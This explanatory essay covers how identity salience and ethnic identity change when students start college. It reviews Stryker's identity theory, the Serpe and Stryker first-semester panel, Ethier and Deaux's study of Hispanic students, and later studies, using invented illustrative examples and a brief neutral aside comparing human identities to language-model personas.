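# How identity salience changes after major life transitions such as starting college

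## What does it mean for an identity to become more or less salient?

Identity theory is a branch of sociological social psychology that deals with role identities, the parts of the self people take from their social roles. The same person may be a student, a daughter, an athlete and a churchgoer, and she has internalized the expectations that come with each role. The American sociologist Sheldon Stryker proposed the theory in 1968 to explain why people act on some of their role identities more readily than others. The field is still active, and in *What Does the Next Decade of Identity Theory Hold?*, Brenner, Harrod and colleagues (2026) crowdsourced an answer to where the research should go next.

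Identity salience is the likelihood that a person will invoke a given identity across situations. A person's salience hierarchy ranks their identities from most to least salient. Stryker attributed this order to the person's relationships. Someone who leaves one set of relationships for another, by going to college, marrying, having a child or retiring, should therefore end up with a different order. Researchers can test this prediction, but they need to specify carefully what findings would support it.

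### From relationships to choices

Stryker started with a premise from the philosopher George Herbert Mead, that society shapes the self and the self shapes social behaviour. *The Symbolic Interactionist Perspective and Identity Theory* (Serpe and Stryker, 2011) explains that nobody can test this premise as stated, because all three terms are too broad to measure. Stryker therefore replaced each term with a narrower one. Society became commitment, the degree to which a person's relationships depend on holding a role. The self became identity salience, and social behaviour became role choice, which is choosing to meet the expectations of one role rather than another. In his version, commitment shapes salience, which shapes role choice.

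In his standard example, two men have a free weekend afternoon, and one takes his children to the zoo while the other plays golf with his friends. Stryker explained the difference by the men's social ties. Suppose the first man's friends are mostly other parents, and his relatives see him mainly when he brings the children to visit. If he stopped acting as a father, he would lose much of this contact. The golfer may love his children just as much, but his closest friends and half his business contacts come through the club. Being a father should then rank higher in the first man's hierarchy and being a golfer higher in the second man's, and each should choose his afternoon accordingly.

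"Commitment" can be slightly misleading here because in ordinary speech it suggests resolve or belief. Stryker took his sense of the word from Kornhauser's 1962 research on leaders of a radical movement, some of whom stayed in their positions despite clear evidence that the movement could not reach its goals. Those who stayed had spouses in the movement, social lives that revolved around other members, and incomes that depended on movement work. Leaders who had been drawn away from those relationships left. On this account, people stayed because of how much else they would lose by leaving.

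There are two kinds of commitment. Interactional commitment is the number and extent of the ties that depend on a role, and affective commitment is the emotional weight of those ties. Stets and Serpe's handbook chapter *Identity Theory* lists the usual survey questions for each. For interactional commitment, researchers ask how often people do things with others connected to the identity, and how much time and money they spend on activities related to it. For affective commitment, they ask how much people would miss those others, how close they are to them and how important the others are. One kind can be strong while the other is weak. A student may see forty teammates every day and miss none of them over the summer, yet care a great deal about a weekly phone call with her grandmother. The time and money questions fit the definition a little loosely, because a runner who trains alone can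 spend a lot of both without having many ties.

(There is a further complication. In the sociologist Peter Burke's branch of identity theory, commitment means how hard a person works to get others to see her as she sees herself. Stryker's chain needs the relational meaning.)

Stryker and Serpe ran the first test of the chain from commitment to salience to behavior, using face-to-face interviews with 328 adults in a large Midwestern city in 1978. People with more religious commitment had a more salient religious identity, and people with a more salient religious identity spent more time in the religious role. These results fit the chain, but they would also appear if devout people sought out devout friends. Researchers can't distinguish these explanations from a single round of interviews.

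Commitment is the smallest unit of social structure in the theory, and it lies between the person and larger structures such as class and ethnicity. Serpe and Stryker report from a 2005 study that education, income, age, gender and ethnicity had real but rather weak effects on commitment, while overlap between people's sets of roles had a strong effect. Roles overlap when the same people appear in several parts of someone's life, such as a teammate who is also a neighbour and attends the same church. Someone who moves far away can lose a lot of this overlap at once.

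### Asking people what they would mention

To measure salience, researchers ask people to imagine meeting someone for the first time, such as a coworker, a person of the opposite sex or a friend of a friend. People then rate how certain they are that they would mention a particular identity. Stets and Serpe describe a scale from "almost certainly would not" to "almost certainly would". Researchers combine the answers into a score for that identity and compare scores to rank several identities in a hierarchy.

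The variety of listeners matters because salience is the likelihood that a person will invoke an identity across situations. Someone who would bring up her running only with other runners has an identity that depends on the company she is in. Stets and Serpe illustrate high salience with a man who, while giving a professional talk unrelated to families, mentions that he has become a grandfather, though nothing in the situation calls for it.

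This measure relies on people's predictions of what they would say in conversation, but it stands in for a much wider range of behaviour. Hinton, Koc and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic and contextual identity salience*, point out that people with a stigmatised identity may keep quiet about it to protect themselves, and that the effort of hiding it may bring it to mind more often. The mention question would then give a low score to an identity the person thinks about almost constantly. Hinton and colleagues' own questionnaire, developed with LGBTIQA+ participants, measures awareness of an identity instead. Awareness isn't quite what Stryker meant by salience, since a person can be aware of an identity all day and never act on it. They also accept that the older question may suit roles such as parent. But their objection would still apply, for example, to a religious student who arrives on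 a campus where she expects people to laugh at her faith.

How likely people are to mention an identity depends partly on whether the listener already knows about it. Two first-year students who meet in a dormitory have little reason to tell each other that they are students, so a low salience score for "student" might only reflect that they are surrounded by other students.

Prominence, also called psychological centrality, is how important a person says an identity is to her, whereas salience is how likely she is to invoke it. Stryker and Serpe found in 1994 that the two were related but largely independent, and researchers have since tested which comes first.

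In social identity theory, a related tradition that deals with group membership, an identity is "salient" when it is active at that moment. Stets and Burke (2000), in *Identity Theory and Social Identity Theory*, write that social identity theorists seem to treat the probability of an identity being active as either 0 or 1, while identity theorists use the whole range in between.

### Points, ranks and other people

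"Her student identity became more salient" can mean that its salience score went up, that it moved up in rank among her own identities, or that it rose relative to other people's student identities. Any of these can happen without the others.

Maya, an invented student, answers the salience questions in June, before she moves away to college, and again in December. Each score is out of 10.

| Identity | June score | June rank | December score | December rank |
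|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter | 9 | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| Runner | 7 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Student | 4 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Violinist | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

Maya's student identity has gained two points, more than any of the others, but it still ranks third. Her runner identity has gained one point and now ranks first, because her daughter identity lost two points over the same months. If Maya has a free hour and could spend it at the track or in the library, the theory still predicts that she is more likely to go to the track. But over a whole term there will be many occasions when running isn't an option, and on those the two-point gain should make her more likely to act as a student than she was before.

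In June, Maya and two invented classmates have student scores of 4, 6 and 8. If they score 6, 8 and 10 in December, the average has risen from 6 to 8 but their ranking is the same. If they instead score 8, 6 and 4, the average is still 6, so a researcher who looked only at averages would find no change, even though Maya and one classmate have swapped places.

Stryker's claim about role choice is about how identities rank within one person, whereas many of the statistics in this literature compare people on a single identity. Evidence about one is not necessarily evidence about the other, because every student in a sample could keep her place among her classmates on an identity while the order of her own identities reversed.

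### Why starting college is a good test

Serpe and Stryker wrote in 1987 that, under the theory, when the kind and amount of a person's role relationships change, the content of the self and the salience order of its identities should change to match in the long run. Moving alone should not change salience, so if someone rebuilds the same sort of relationships in a new place, her identities should stay as salient as they were. Serpe and Stryker reported roughly this pattern for first-year students.

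Ethier and Deaux (1994) asked a closely related question about identification, which is how strongly a person feels that belonging to a group is part of who she is. What happens to her identification when she leaves a context that supports it and moves into another?

The effect of losing relationships on an identity's salience is usually hard to study, because people tend to drop relationships after they have begun to lose interest in the role. A runner who is bored with running stops going to training and then stops seeing her team. Her ties and the salience of her runner identity fall together, but it would be a mistake to say that one caused the other. When Maya goes to college, she stops seeing her team because it is in another town, and she may be as keen on running as ever. The move breaks her ties for reasons that have little to do with how she feels about running, so it is about as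 close to an experiment as this subject gets.

Starting college is also practical to study. The date is known months ahead, so researchers can question people beforehand. Many students make the same move in the same week. Some find a new team or congregation within days, some never do, and some keep living at home, so researchers can compare them.

Starting college is still not an experiment, because nobody assigns students at random to colleges or to success in finding a new team. Stets and Burke stress that, on Stryker's view, people seek out chances to enact a highly salient identity, and they cite the finding that first-year students tended to decorate their rooms as they had at home. If Maya joins the college running club because running was already near the top of her hierarchy, then salience has produced the tie. Leaving home may be a fairly clean break, but students partly choose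 the ties they form afterwards.

### What a panel study adds

Sorting out which came first requires questioning the same people more than once. A study that does this is a panel study, and each round of questions is a wave. With two waves, a researcher can fit an equation like this one for a single identity:

$$S_2 = a + bS_1 + cC_1 + e$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are salience at the first and second waves, $C_1$ is commitment at the first wave, $a$ is a constant and $e$ is whatever the equation leaves unexplained.

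The stability coefficient, $b$, is the effect of salience at one wave on salience at the next. *Critical events at critical times?*, a paper on the early careers of women and men, argues that people generally maintain a sense of continuity in their identities because they need one to behave effectively, which is some reason to expect $b$ to be high. But $b$ can be high even when everyone's score changes. In the example where three students went from 4, 6 and 8 to 6, 8 and 10, a line through the scores has a slope of exactly 1, and the constant accounts for the two points that everybody gained. A low $b$ may mean that people's positions relative to one another changed, or that the questions are unreliable and the same person gives different answers from one week to the next.

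The number $c$ is the cross-lagged effect, the effect of earlier commitment on later salience with earlier salience held constant. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that a researcher expresses every measure in standard deviations and finds that $c$ is 0.2. If two students start out with equally salient runner identities, but one has running ties that are a standard deviation stronger, the equation predicts that her runner identity will be 0.2 standard deviations more salient than the other student's at the second wave. Earlier salience can't explain this difference because it was the same for both students.

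A second equation uses earlier salience to predict later commitment. Comparing the two cross-lagged effects gives some idea of which influence is stronger. Stryker never claimed that influence runs only from ties to salience, so a sizeable effect of salience on commitment would not refute him. Repeatedly finding no effect of commitment on salience would be a much bigger problem for his theory.

Cross-lagged effects are better evidence than a single survey, but differences in sociability can bias them. An outgoing student probably has more ties of every sort and is also more willing to tell strangers about herself, which is what the salience questions measure. Controlling for her earlier salience removes some of this bias, but perhaps not all. The timing of the surveys also matters. If losing a team lowers salience within two weeks and the waves are three months apart, much of the effect will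 appear as a correlation within one wave, and the researcher can't tell its direction. If students complete the first questionnaire after they arrive, the researcher has already missed part of the change.

### Language models

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. One model can enact many personas, which are recognisable characters with their own traits and manner. Developers can change which persona appears by fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output). The context can also change the persona, but it leaves the weights unchanged. Context is the text given to a model before it responds, including instructions, conversation and stored notes. The comparison with people is worth trying because both have several characters available, one of which comes forward more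 readily than the rest, and events can change which one that is. But a model has no team or family to move away from, so a similar pattern would not show a similar cause.

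## What happened to students' identities in their first months at college?

Serpe and Stryker followed up the 1978 interviews with a panel study of 320 first-year college students, who filled in questionnaires three times during their first semester. The questionnaires covered six identities: student, athletic or recreational, extracurricular, personal involvements (presumably friendships and similar close ties), dating, and family.

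Studying six identities is a better test than studying one, because the move to college affects them differently. A college gives every new student classmates, teachers and a timetable, so she gains ties that support her student identity without having to look for them. Most of her athletic and extracurricular ties stay in her home town, and she has to find a new team or orchestra if she wants one. She still has her family, but she can't see them on an ordinary weekday. If an identity's salience depends on the ties that support it, these identities shouldn't all change in the same direction.

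The timing is less ideal because even the first questionnaire fell within the semester, so the panel may have missed whatever changed in the students' first days away. An American semester lasts about fifteen weeks, so the waves were only weeks apart, and researchers can't use them to tell whether a change lasted into the second year. The 320 students are those who responded at all three points, which leaves out anyone who dropped out of college in October, and some of those students may have changed the most.

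Serpe published five papers and chapters from these data between 1987 and 1994, some with Stryker and some alone. Accounts of the panel differ on how many identities it covered, partly because the analyses didn't all use the same ones. Stryker and Serpe (1994) analysed only four in *Identity Salience and Psychological Centrality*. All five publications draw on the same 320 people, so agreement among them is much weaker support than agreement among five separate samples would be.

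### Which influence was stronger

In 1987 Serpe used all three waves to compare the effect of commitment on salience with the reverse effect. He found that each influenced the other but that commitment had the larger effect, as Stryker's chain requires. A student who already thinks of herself as an athlete will look for a team, but being on one should strengthen her athletic identity more than that identity helps her join one.

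A simple version of such a model puts the earlier equation for salience next to a matching one for commitment. If every score is in standard deviations above or below the average student, the constants drop out:

$$S_{t+1} = bS_t + cC_t + e$$

$$C_{t+1} = dC_t + fS_t + u$$

The first line is the same as before, except that $t$ can be any wave. In the second line, $d$ is the stability of commitment, $f$ is the effect of salience on later ties, and $u$ is the unexplained part. Serpe found that $c$ and $f$ are both above zero and that $c$ is larger.

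Two invented students illustrate how this would work over a semester. Tom arrives with an athletic identity of average salience but makes many athletic ties, because his roommate and half his corridor row. Leah's athletic identity is a standard deviation more salient than average, but she has only an average number of athletic ties. Suppose $b$ and $d$ are both 0.7, $c$ is 0.2 and $f$ is 0.1.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
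|---|---|---|---|
| Tom's salience | 0 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Tom's commitment | 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Leah's salience | 1 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Leah's commitment | 0 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

By the third wave, Tom's extra ties have raised the salience of his athletic identity by 0.28, while Leah's extra salience has raised her commitment by only half as much. (Her salience falls and his commitment falls because, in a model like this, unusual scores drift back towards the average unless something holds them up.)

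One plausible reason for the imbalance is that students control how hard they look for ties but not what they find. Leah can go to every tryout and still be cut, or she can want to row at a college that has no river. Tom didn't need any prior interest in rowing, because the rowers next door kept inviting him along.

The size of the imbalance matters, and Serpe and Stryker give only its direction when they summarise the 1987 paper. Values of 0.21 for $c$ and 0.19 for $f$ would fit their description as well as 0.30 and 0.05 would, though the first pair would be hardly any reason to put commitment before salience. A full set of results would also be quite large. With six identities, two intervals between waves and influence in both directions, there are 24 cross-lagged effects, and at the usual 5% threshold about one of them would come out statistically significant by luck even if none were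 real. It would be useful to know how many of the 24 followed the overall pattern. (Whether a cross-lagged effect is a causal effect at all is a separate problem.)

### Why the same study counts as evidence of stability

In a 1992 review of research on the self-concept over time, the sociologist David Demo read Serpe's study as evidence that the self is stable. Demo's reading and Serpe's own can both be right.

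In the table, Leah's athletic identity is more salient than Tom's at both the start and the end of the semester. A researcher could conclude from $b$, which is 0.7, that students mostly keep their places relative to one another, and from $c$ that ties are what move them. Both coefficients come from the same two equations. Commitment can have twice the effect that salience has and still be too weak to reorder many students in fifteen weeks, because a student's salience in October is the largest influence on her salience in December.

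High stability can even increase what ties do in the end. Suppose now that Tom's athletic ties don't drift back to the average, because he has joined the crew and they train together every morning, and that Leah's ties stay average all year. His salience would go from 0 to 0.20 to 0.34 over the three waves, and hers from 1 to 0.70 to 0.49. She would still be ahead when the panel ended. One interval later he would have 0.44 and she would have 0.34. If his ties stayed where they were, his salience would eventually level off at

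$$\frac{c}{1-b} = \frac{0.2}{1-0.7} \approx 0.67.$$

With a stability coefficient of 0.4 and the same $c$, it would level off at only 0.33. The more stable salience is, the more of each small push from a student's relationships remains when the next one comes. So stability over one semester is weak evidence against Stryker, and a panel that stops at Christmas might miss most of the change.

There are also more ordinary reasons to expect stability. Identity theory predicts no change for students who rebuilt their old kinds of relationships at college. Stets and Serpe write that identity theorists expect identities to change constantly but very gradually, so people may notice the change only over months or years. They mean change in what an identity means to someone (what she thinks being a student involves), not in its salience, but it would be odd if salience changed much faster.

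Some of the stability may also come from the method. Students who answer the same questions three times in a semester may remember their earlier answers and repeat them, which would raise the stability coefficients even if their identities were no more stable.

A stability coefficient compares students with one another on one identity at a time, so even a high coefficient doesn't show that each student kept her own order of identities. The claim that "the self is stable" therefore goes slightly beyond what this kind of coefficient can support by itself.

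### Identities that students can choose

Stryker defined salience partly in terms of choice, so his theory should work better where people have a choice. Stets and Serpe cite the 1987 paper for the idea that social environments can be "open" or "closed". In an open environment a person can choose among her identities, while a closed one forces a particular identity on her. Their examples of closed environments are prisons, the military, cults and mental hospitals, and they suggest that entering one can change a person's identities more dramatically than the usual gradual process.

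College is comparatively open, but more so for some identities than for others. The sociologist Peggy Thoits distinguishes between obligatory and voluntary role identities. Society expects people to take on obligatory ones, such as student, worker, spouse and parent. People can leave voluntary ones, such as choir member or triathlete, when the burdens outweigh the benefits. By this standard, the panel's student identity is obligatory, its athletic, extracurricular and dating identities are voluntary, and its personal involvements are more or less voluntary. Family is harder to place because a first-year student can't stop being a daughter but can decide how often to phone.

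Social ties are likely to matter more for voluntary identities than for the student identity. A student with no friends in the debating society can stop going, and after a month she may no longer think to mention it. But she has to attend chemistry even if she has no friends in the class. She has to act as a student for most of the day, and new acquaintances will ask what she is studying. Students probably also differ less in how many academic ties they have, because the college gives everyone a similar set.

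This is a reasonable prediction, but the summary of the 1987 paper in Serpe and Stryker gives a single result for the whole panel, so it doesn't show whether the voluntary identities followed a different pattern. Stryker and Serpe (1994) found a difference between identities, though on another question. They estimated how commitment to a role was related to the salience and psychological centrality of the identity, and how those two were related to the time students spent in the role. For some roles, salience and centrality were independent. Commitment predicted both, and both predicted time in the role, though salience predicted it somewhat better. For other roles, salience and centrality overlapped and explained much of the same variation in students' time.

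According to Stets and Serpe, the athletic and extracurricular identities could be both salient and central, while the academic and personal-involvement identities could be salient without being central. The academic result fits the argument about choice, because students have to attend and talk about their courses whether or not being a student is important to how they see themselves. Playing volleyball is optional, so the students who would mention it to a stranger are mostly those who care about it.

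Personal involvements don't fit the pattern, because friendships are about as voluntary as anything a first-year student does. Students may mention their friends so readily because friends are part of nearly every story about their week. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and Stryker and Serpe concluded that they could not clearly say when salience and centrality overlap. They advised researchers to measure both.

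### Thinking and planning

Thinking often about an identity, as well as having ties connected to it, might keep it near the top of a student's hierarchy. Cognitive social psychologists had argued that the ways people think about themselves help to determine what they do, and in *The cerebral self*, Serpe (1991) argued for adding this kind of thinking to identity theory. He wanted to know whether thinking about and planning activity connected with an identity affected its salience directly, rather than through commitment.

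Using the same panel, he found that students who spent more time thinking about and planning what they would do in a role had a more salient identity in that role, and that affective commitment also raised salience.

This matters for a move away from home because students can keep thinking about an identity after leaving behind the relationships tied to it. A runner who has left her team can still plan her winter training, check her old teammates' times and work out how fast she must run to qualify for a spring race, all on her own. This might keep her runner identity salient for weeks or months after her running ties have gone, and a researcher who measured only the ties would miss what was sustaining it. Affective commitment might work in a similar way, since she can go on missing her teammates without seeing them.

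Someone who has spent the summer reading course catalogues and imagining herself in lectures may also arrive at college with a fairly salient student identity. The first-semester panel can't test this properly because it has no questionnaire from the summer.

Treating thinking as a separate source of salience has two problems. First, people plan for the things they already care about, so a salient identity should lead to planning, just as planning should make an identity more salient. Second, other people prompt much of this planning. If the crew captain messages Tom every evening about the next morning's session, Tom will think about rowing every evening. His ties then affect salience partly through his thoughts, so a model that holds thinking constant will underestimate the importance of commitment.

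The link between thinking about an identity and its salience probably doesn't hold for everyone, either. A person with one of the stigmatised identities that Hinton and colleagues discuss, for example, may think about it all day because she is working out how to avoid mentioning it. This problem would have affected relatively few of Serpe's respondents, since most students in the 1980s could talk freely about the six identities he studied (though dating was an exception for some).

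### Students in Northern Ireland

Results from one American panel need to be checked against results from students elsewhere. In *Identity change in Northern Ireland*, Cassidy and Trew (2004) followed 124 young people through the transition to university, questioning them twice. Using Stryker's framework, they measured salience, affective commitment and interactional commitment for five identities: family member, friend, student, national and religious.

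Religious identity became more salient in absolute terms between the waves, but the relative salience of the national and religious identities didn't change. Both can be true, just as Maya's student identity could gain two points and still rank third. An identity can also gain points without gaining on the others if they all rise by the same amount.

The relative result is more relevant to Stryker's claim about role choice, but an absolute rise matters too, particularly for religion in Northern Ireland. Most pupils there go to schools where nearly everyone shares their religious background, but the universities are more mixed. Telling a classmate that you are Catholic therefore gives her no information at school, but it might at university, where it might also be a risk.

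At least two explanations for the rise remain. An identity theorist would look for new relationships, such as friends from the chaplaincy or a prayer group. A social identity theorist would expect religion to come to mind more often because members of the other group are now around, even if the student has made no religious friends. Cassidy and Trew's measures of commitment can help distinguish between these explanations, because only the first requires a connection between religious ties and religious salience.

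Their regressions gave identity theory some support, but the results for religious identity suggested a difference between Catholics and Protestants. Partial support is about what one would expect from a sample of this size even if the theory were correct. Suppose that one standard deviation of extra commitment raises later salience by 0.1 standard deviations. Suppose also that earlier salience and commitment have a correlation of 0.5 and together explain half the variation in later salience. A study of 320 students would then find a statistically significant effect a little under 60% of the time, and a study of 124 only about 27% of the time. If the smaller study tested five identities, it would on average find a significant effect for one or two of them.

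The evidence for a difference between Catholics and Protestants is even weaker, because it comes from comparing two parts of an already small sample. If the 124 students were evenly split and the same assumptions held, the effect of commitment would have to differ between the groups by about 0.3 to be statistically significant. That is a very large gap for two groups of teenagers from the same place. The study would usually miss a real difference of a more plausible size, and any difference that did reach significance would probably be an overestimate.

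The finding isn't implausible, though. Serpe and Stryker also describe a telephone survey of adults in southern California in which self-esteem raised the salience of the family identity among white and African-American respondents but had no significant effect among Latinos. So there is some precedent for the sources of salience varying between groups, even if Stryker's basic chain doesn't account for this.

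National identity is a harder case for the theory than religion, because it is difficult to say which relationships depend on it. A student who gave up rowing would lose her crewmates. If she stopped feeling Irish or British, she might lose some friends in Northern Ireland, where national feeling and social circles often go together, but she would struggle to say which ones. Stets and Serpe distinguish identities based on broad social categories from those based on roles or on groups whose members do things together. Starting university greatly changes who a student spends her days with, but it may barely affect whatever sustains her sense of nationality. If so, Stryker would have predicted the lack of change in its relative salience, but the same result would appear if his theory didn't apply to national identity at all.

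## What happens to an old identity when its supports are left behind?

Whether an old identity fades depends on whether the person can replace the relationships that supported it. In Serpe and Stryker's (1987) first-semester panel, students who re-established their earlier kinds of relationship at college kept the same identity structure. For students who couldn't, the affected identities became less salient, and the drop was larger the less of their old social life they rebuilt.

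A stable salience score doesn't mean that the move had no effect. Maya's answers in December may match her answers in September because she spent the autumn going to trials and introducing herself to other runners. A researcher who measured only salience would miss this and wrongly conclude that her identities don't depend on her relationships.

Some ties have no obvious replacement. Serpe and Stryker studied this problem in 1993 among students whose family identity was highly salient but who lived too far from home to act on it easily. Those with strong family ties before college were much more likely than others to form new relationships that were close in the way their family relationships had been. It isn't clear how these new relationships affect the family identity. A student can tell her roommate about her sister, but nobody at college depends on her being a daughter, so she may have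 replaced the closeness without gaining any new support for that role.

### Forty-five students at two Ivy League universities

Ethnic identity is a useful comparison because a student can't drop it the way she can drop running. In the late 1980s, Ethier and Deaux, in *Negotiating Social Identity When Contexts Change*, followed Hispanic students through their first year at two Ivy League universities where most students were Anglo. Of the 65 students they telephoned, 45 (28 men and 17 women) gave a first interview in late November or early December, and 36 of those also gave interviews in both February and May.

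At the first interview, the students reported where their parents were born, what language the family spoke, and how many of their neighbours and high-school friends were Hispanic. At the later interviews, they reported how much they took part in Hispanic activities at college and what share of their current friends were Hispanic. At every interview, they also rated how important being Hispanic was to them and answered four questions about identification, such as whether being Hispanic was an important part of their self-image.

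| | Nov–Dec | February | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance of being Hispanic (1 to 7) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Correlation of ethnic identity with home background | .42 | .26 | .19 |
| Correlation with the importance of being a son or daughter | .30 | .34 | .14 |
| Correlation with Hispanic activities at college | – | .55 | .62 |

The average strength of students' ethnic identity barely changed, but the factors associated with a strong identity did. In November, students who felt strongly Hispanic tended to have grown up in Hispanic neighbourhoods and to speak Spanish with their parents. By May, these factors were only weakly related to how strongly students felt Hispanic. Those with a strong identity were now much more likely to be the students who had Hispanic friends at college and went to Hispanic events there.

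In what Ethier and Deaux called remooring, a student moves an existing identity from its old social supports to new ones. The identity can stay as strong as it was because the new supports maintain it. The students' descriptions of what being Hispanic meant to them fit this idea. In February, 71% of them mentioned background, such as language or family, compared with 48% in May.

The evidence that students' identity gained a new support is stronger than the evidence that it lost the old one. A correlation of .55 is large and unlikely to arise by chance, even with about 40 students. The fall in home background's correlation with identification, from .42 to .19, is weaker evidence than it looks, because old circumstances predict anyone's feelings less well as those feelings change. Identification in November had a correlation of .82 with identification in May. If home background affected later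 identification only through November identification, its expected correlation in May would be about .42 × .82, or .34. A further drop from .34 to .19 could easily be chance in a sample of 36.

Ethier and Deaux thought it striking that the new links replaced the old support instead of adding to it. Home background still mattered, though, because it affected who joined in. Students from more Hispanic backgrounds took part in more Hispanic activities at college, with a correlation of .41. Multiplying this by the .55 between activities and identification gives about .23, close to the .26 that Ethier and Deaux found between background and identification in February. So background may have influenced identification almost entirely by leading students to the people who now supported that identification.

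They suspected that this sort of replacement is especially characteristic of identities, like ethnicity, that don't depend on particular role relationships. This seems plausible, because many different people can support a student's sense of being Hispanic, while her identity as a daughter depends on her own parents.

### Two paths through the same year

Ethier and Deaux concluded that students were moving in opposite directions even though the average stayed flat. Elena and Daniel are invented examples of such students. Elena grew up in a mostly Hispanic neighbourhood and speaks Spanish at home. Daniel has one Hispanic parent, speaks English at home and had few Hispanic friends at school.

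Students with backgrounds like Elena's were more likely to join Hispanic activities and make Hispanic friends at college. The more involved students were, the more their identification grew between February and May. Once Ethier and Deaux controlled for identification in February, involvement explained 30% of the variance in how identification changed over those months. This is a very large effect by the standards of the field, though students whose identification was already growing may also have gone to more events.

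Daniel's path involves identity threat, meaning any experience that challenges the meaning or value of an identity. Ethier and Deaux asked students, for example, whether their ethnicity felt incompatible with the new people they were meeting, and whether they felt unable to talk to friends at college about their family or culture. Students with weaker Hispanic backgrounds reported more threat. Those who reported more threat in November became less glad to be Hispanic from November to February, and also from February to May. Students who felt worse about being Hispanic in February identified less strongly as Hispanic by May, particularly if their background was weak.

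The order of these steps makes sense for a group that people can't leave. Henri Tajfel, who developed social identity theory, predicted that people would leave a group if belonging to it made them feel bad about themselves. Daniel can't stop being Hispanic, but he can come to care less about it. Elena would have more to lose by caring less, because being Hispanic is part of so much of her life. She might therefore put up with feeling bad about the group for longer.

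Ethier and Deaux suggest that students with less attachment to the group felt more threatened because the university classed them as Hispanic when they didn't particularly think of themselves that way, and because other Hispanic students may not have fully accepted them either, for instance if they didn't speak Spanish. Some students were clearly ambivalent about the label. The researchers had found participants through university lists and telephone directories, and 13% of them didn't claim a Hispanic identity at the first interview even when asked directly.

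The two paths also help to rule out the simpler explanation that being outnumbered makes people more conscious of their group and therefore more attached to it. Elena and Daniel are equally outnumbered, yet their identification moves in opposite directions. The contrast between home and college could still explain Elena's case, because moving from a Hispanic neighbourhood to an Anglo campus would be a bigger shock for her. Ethier and Deaux point out that their results fit this explanation too, and they can't separate it from the effect of her new friends because the students who faced the biggest contrast also joined in most.

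One step in Elena's path is hard to reconcile with the fading correlation. Ethier and Deaux report that students with stronger backgrounds gained identification between November and February, with their November identification held constant. That would require background to correlate with February identification at more than about .30, which is the November correlation (.42) multiplied by the correlation between identification in the two months (.72). The published figure is .26. The discrepancy may have a simple explanation, since Ethier and Deaux describe the November figure as a correlation with importance, not identification, and six students had dropped out by February. Still, the discrepancy makes the early gain less certain than the later one.

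### What the interviews could not pick up

Ethier and Deaux acknowledged that their sample was small but thought the patterns were strong enough to trust. This is fair for the effect of involvement, but less so for the claim that the threat path applied mainly to students with weak backgrounds. That claim, like the contrast between Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland, depends on dividing an already small sample (here only 36 students). The questions about threat and about how students felt about their group were also not very reliable at the first interview (0.66 for both, where 1 is perfect).

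Threat was also uncommon. Most students on these campuses did not find their ethnicity very hard to reconcile with college. Total scores on the six threat questions could range from 6 to 42, and the average student scored 12 or 13 throughout the year, or about 2 out of 7 on each question.

The lack of a questionnaire from before college is a bigger problem. By late November the students had lived on campus for most of a semester, so the "initial" correlation with home background describes people who had already moved. If identification fell sharply in September and then levelled off, these interviews would show no change. Remooring may also have been well under way, in which case the link with home background was once stronger than .42.

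The measures differ from Stryker's as well. Importance is closer to prominence than to salience, and identification is about belonging to a group. Nobody asked these students whether they would mention being Hispanic to a friend of a friend. The importance ratings do show how the identities ranked, though. Being a friend rose from 5.3 in November to 6.0 in May and being a student from 5.3 to 5.6, and both stayed above being Hispanic throughout. The gap between friend and Hispanic grew from 0.9 to 1.4 points, so being Hispanic became somewhat less important relative to being a friend, even though its own rating held steady.

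These students also left home more completely than students do now. They had no mobile phones and kept up with high-school friends by letter or shared telephone. A student who messages her old friends all day has only partly left her old network, so remooring might be slower today.

### Larger studies of ethnic identity at college

Later studies mostly agree that averages hide movement. They support the involvement path fairly well, but they have barely tested the path through threat.

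*Stability and change in ethnic identity among Latino emerging adults* (Syed, Azmitia and Phinney, 2007) followed 128 Latino students through their first year at two California public universities that differed in how many ethnic-minority and Latino students they had. The average strength of ethnic identity didn't change at either university. But students did move between three groups during the year: those who had worked out what their ethnicity meant to them, those who were still exploring it, and those who had given it little thought.

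Some of this movement would have happened without a move to college. In *Change in Ethnic Identity across the High School Years among Adolescents*, Kiang, Witkow and colleagues (2010) also found no average change among 541 high-school students, but individuals' ethnic identity rose and fell substantially from year to year. These shifts accompanied changes in how close their families were and how many of their peers shared their ethnicity. Because the study compares each student with herself at other times, it is useful support for the idea that identity changes as relationships change. It also shows that researchers need to find more than fluctuation in college students before attributing it to the transition.

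Studies that begin before college can do somewhat better. Sladek, Gusman and Doane (2023), in *Ethnic-Racial Identity Developmental Trajectories Across the Transition to College*, surveyed 206 Latino students five times over three years, starting before they arrived. Exploration, or learning about and taking part in one's ethnic culture, increased. Resolution, a settled sense of what one's ethnicity means, stayed high on average, but it developed differently among students, and these differences were related to how oriented they were towards Latino culture. This is somewhat reminiscent of Elena and Daniel. Syed and Azmitia (2009) found that exploration and commitment to an ethnic identity kept rising during college among 175 students from various backgrounds, at about the same rate in each ethnic group.

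Tsai and Fuligni (2010), in *Change in Ethnic Identity Across the College Transition*, found the reverse for exploration, the effort students put into learning about their ethnic group. They surveyed 458 students from three Los Angeles high schools in their final year and again two years later, when 297 were at four-year colleges and 161 at two-year colleges. Exploration fell from 2.89 to 2.70 out of 5 at four-year colleges and from 2.94 to 2.38 at two-year colleges. Belonging, which is close to identification, didn't change significantly on average. The drop in exploration doesn't necessarily mean a weaker identity, since people stop looking into a question once they are satisfied with the answer.

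Most students at two-year colleges (88%) still lived with their parents, while most at four-year colleges (77%) had moved out. Yet exploration of ethnic identity fell more among the two-year students, and their sense of belonging also fell slightly more (from 3.78 to 3.51, against 3.63 to 3.56), though that second difference could be chance. If an ethnic identity mainly needed its old supports, the students who stayed at home should have held on to it better. Once Tsai and Fuligni had taken account of the type of college, living at home made no difference to any of these changes.

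At four-year colleges, 57% of students had joined at least one club, team or other organised activity, compared with 23% at two-year colleges. Controlling for this difference reduced the gap in exploration between the two kinds of college by about 30%. The activities didn't have to be about ethnicity. A student in an ethnically mixed orchestra, for example, may explain her family's holidays to the other violinists and have to look up some of the details.

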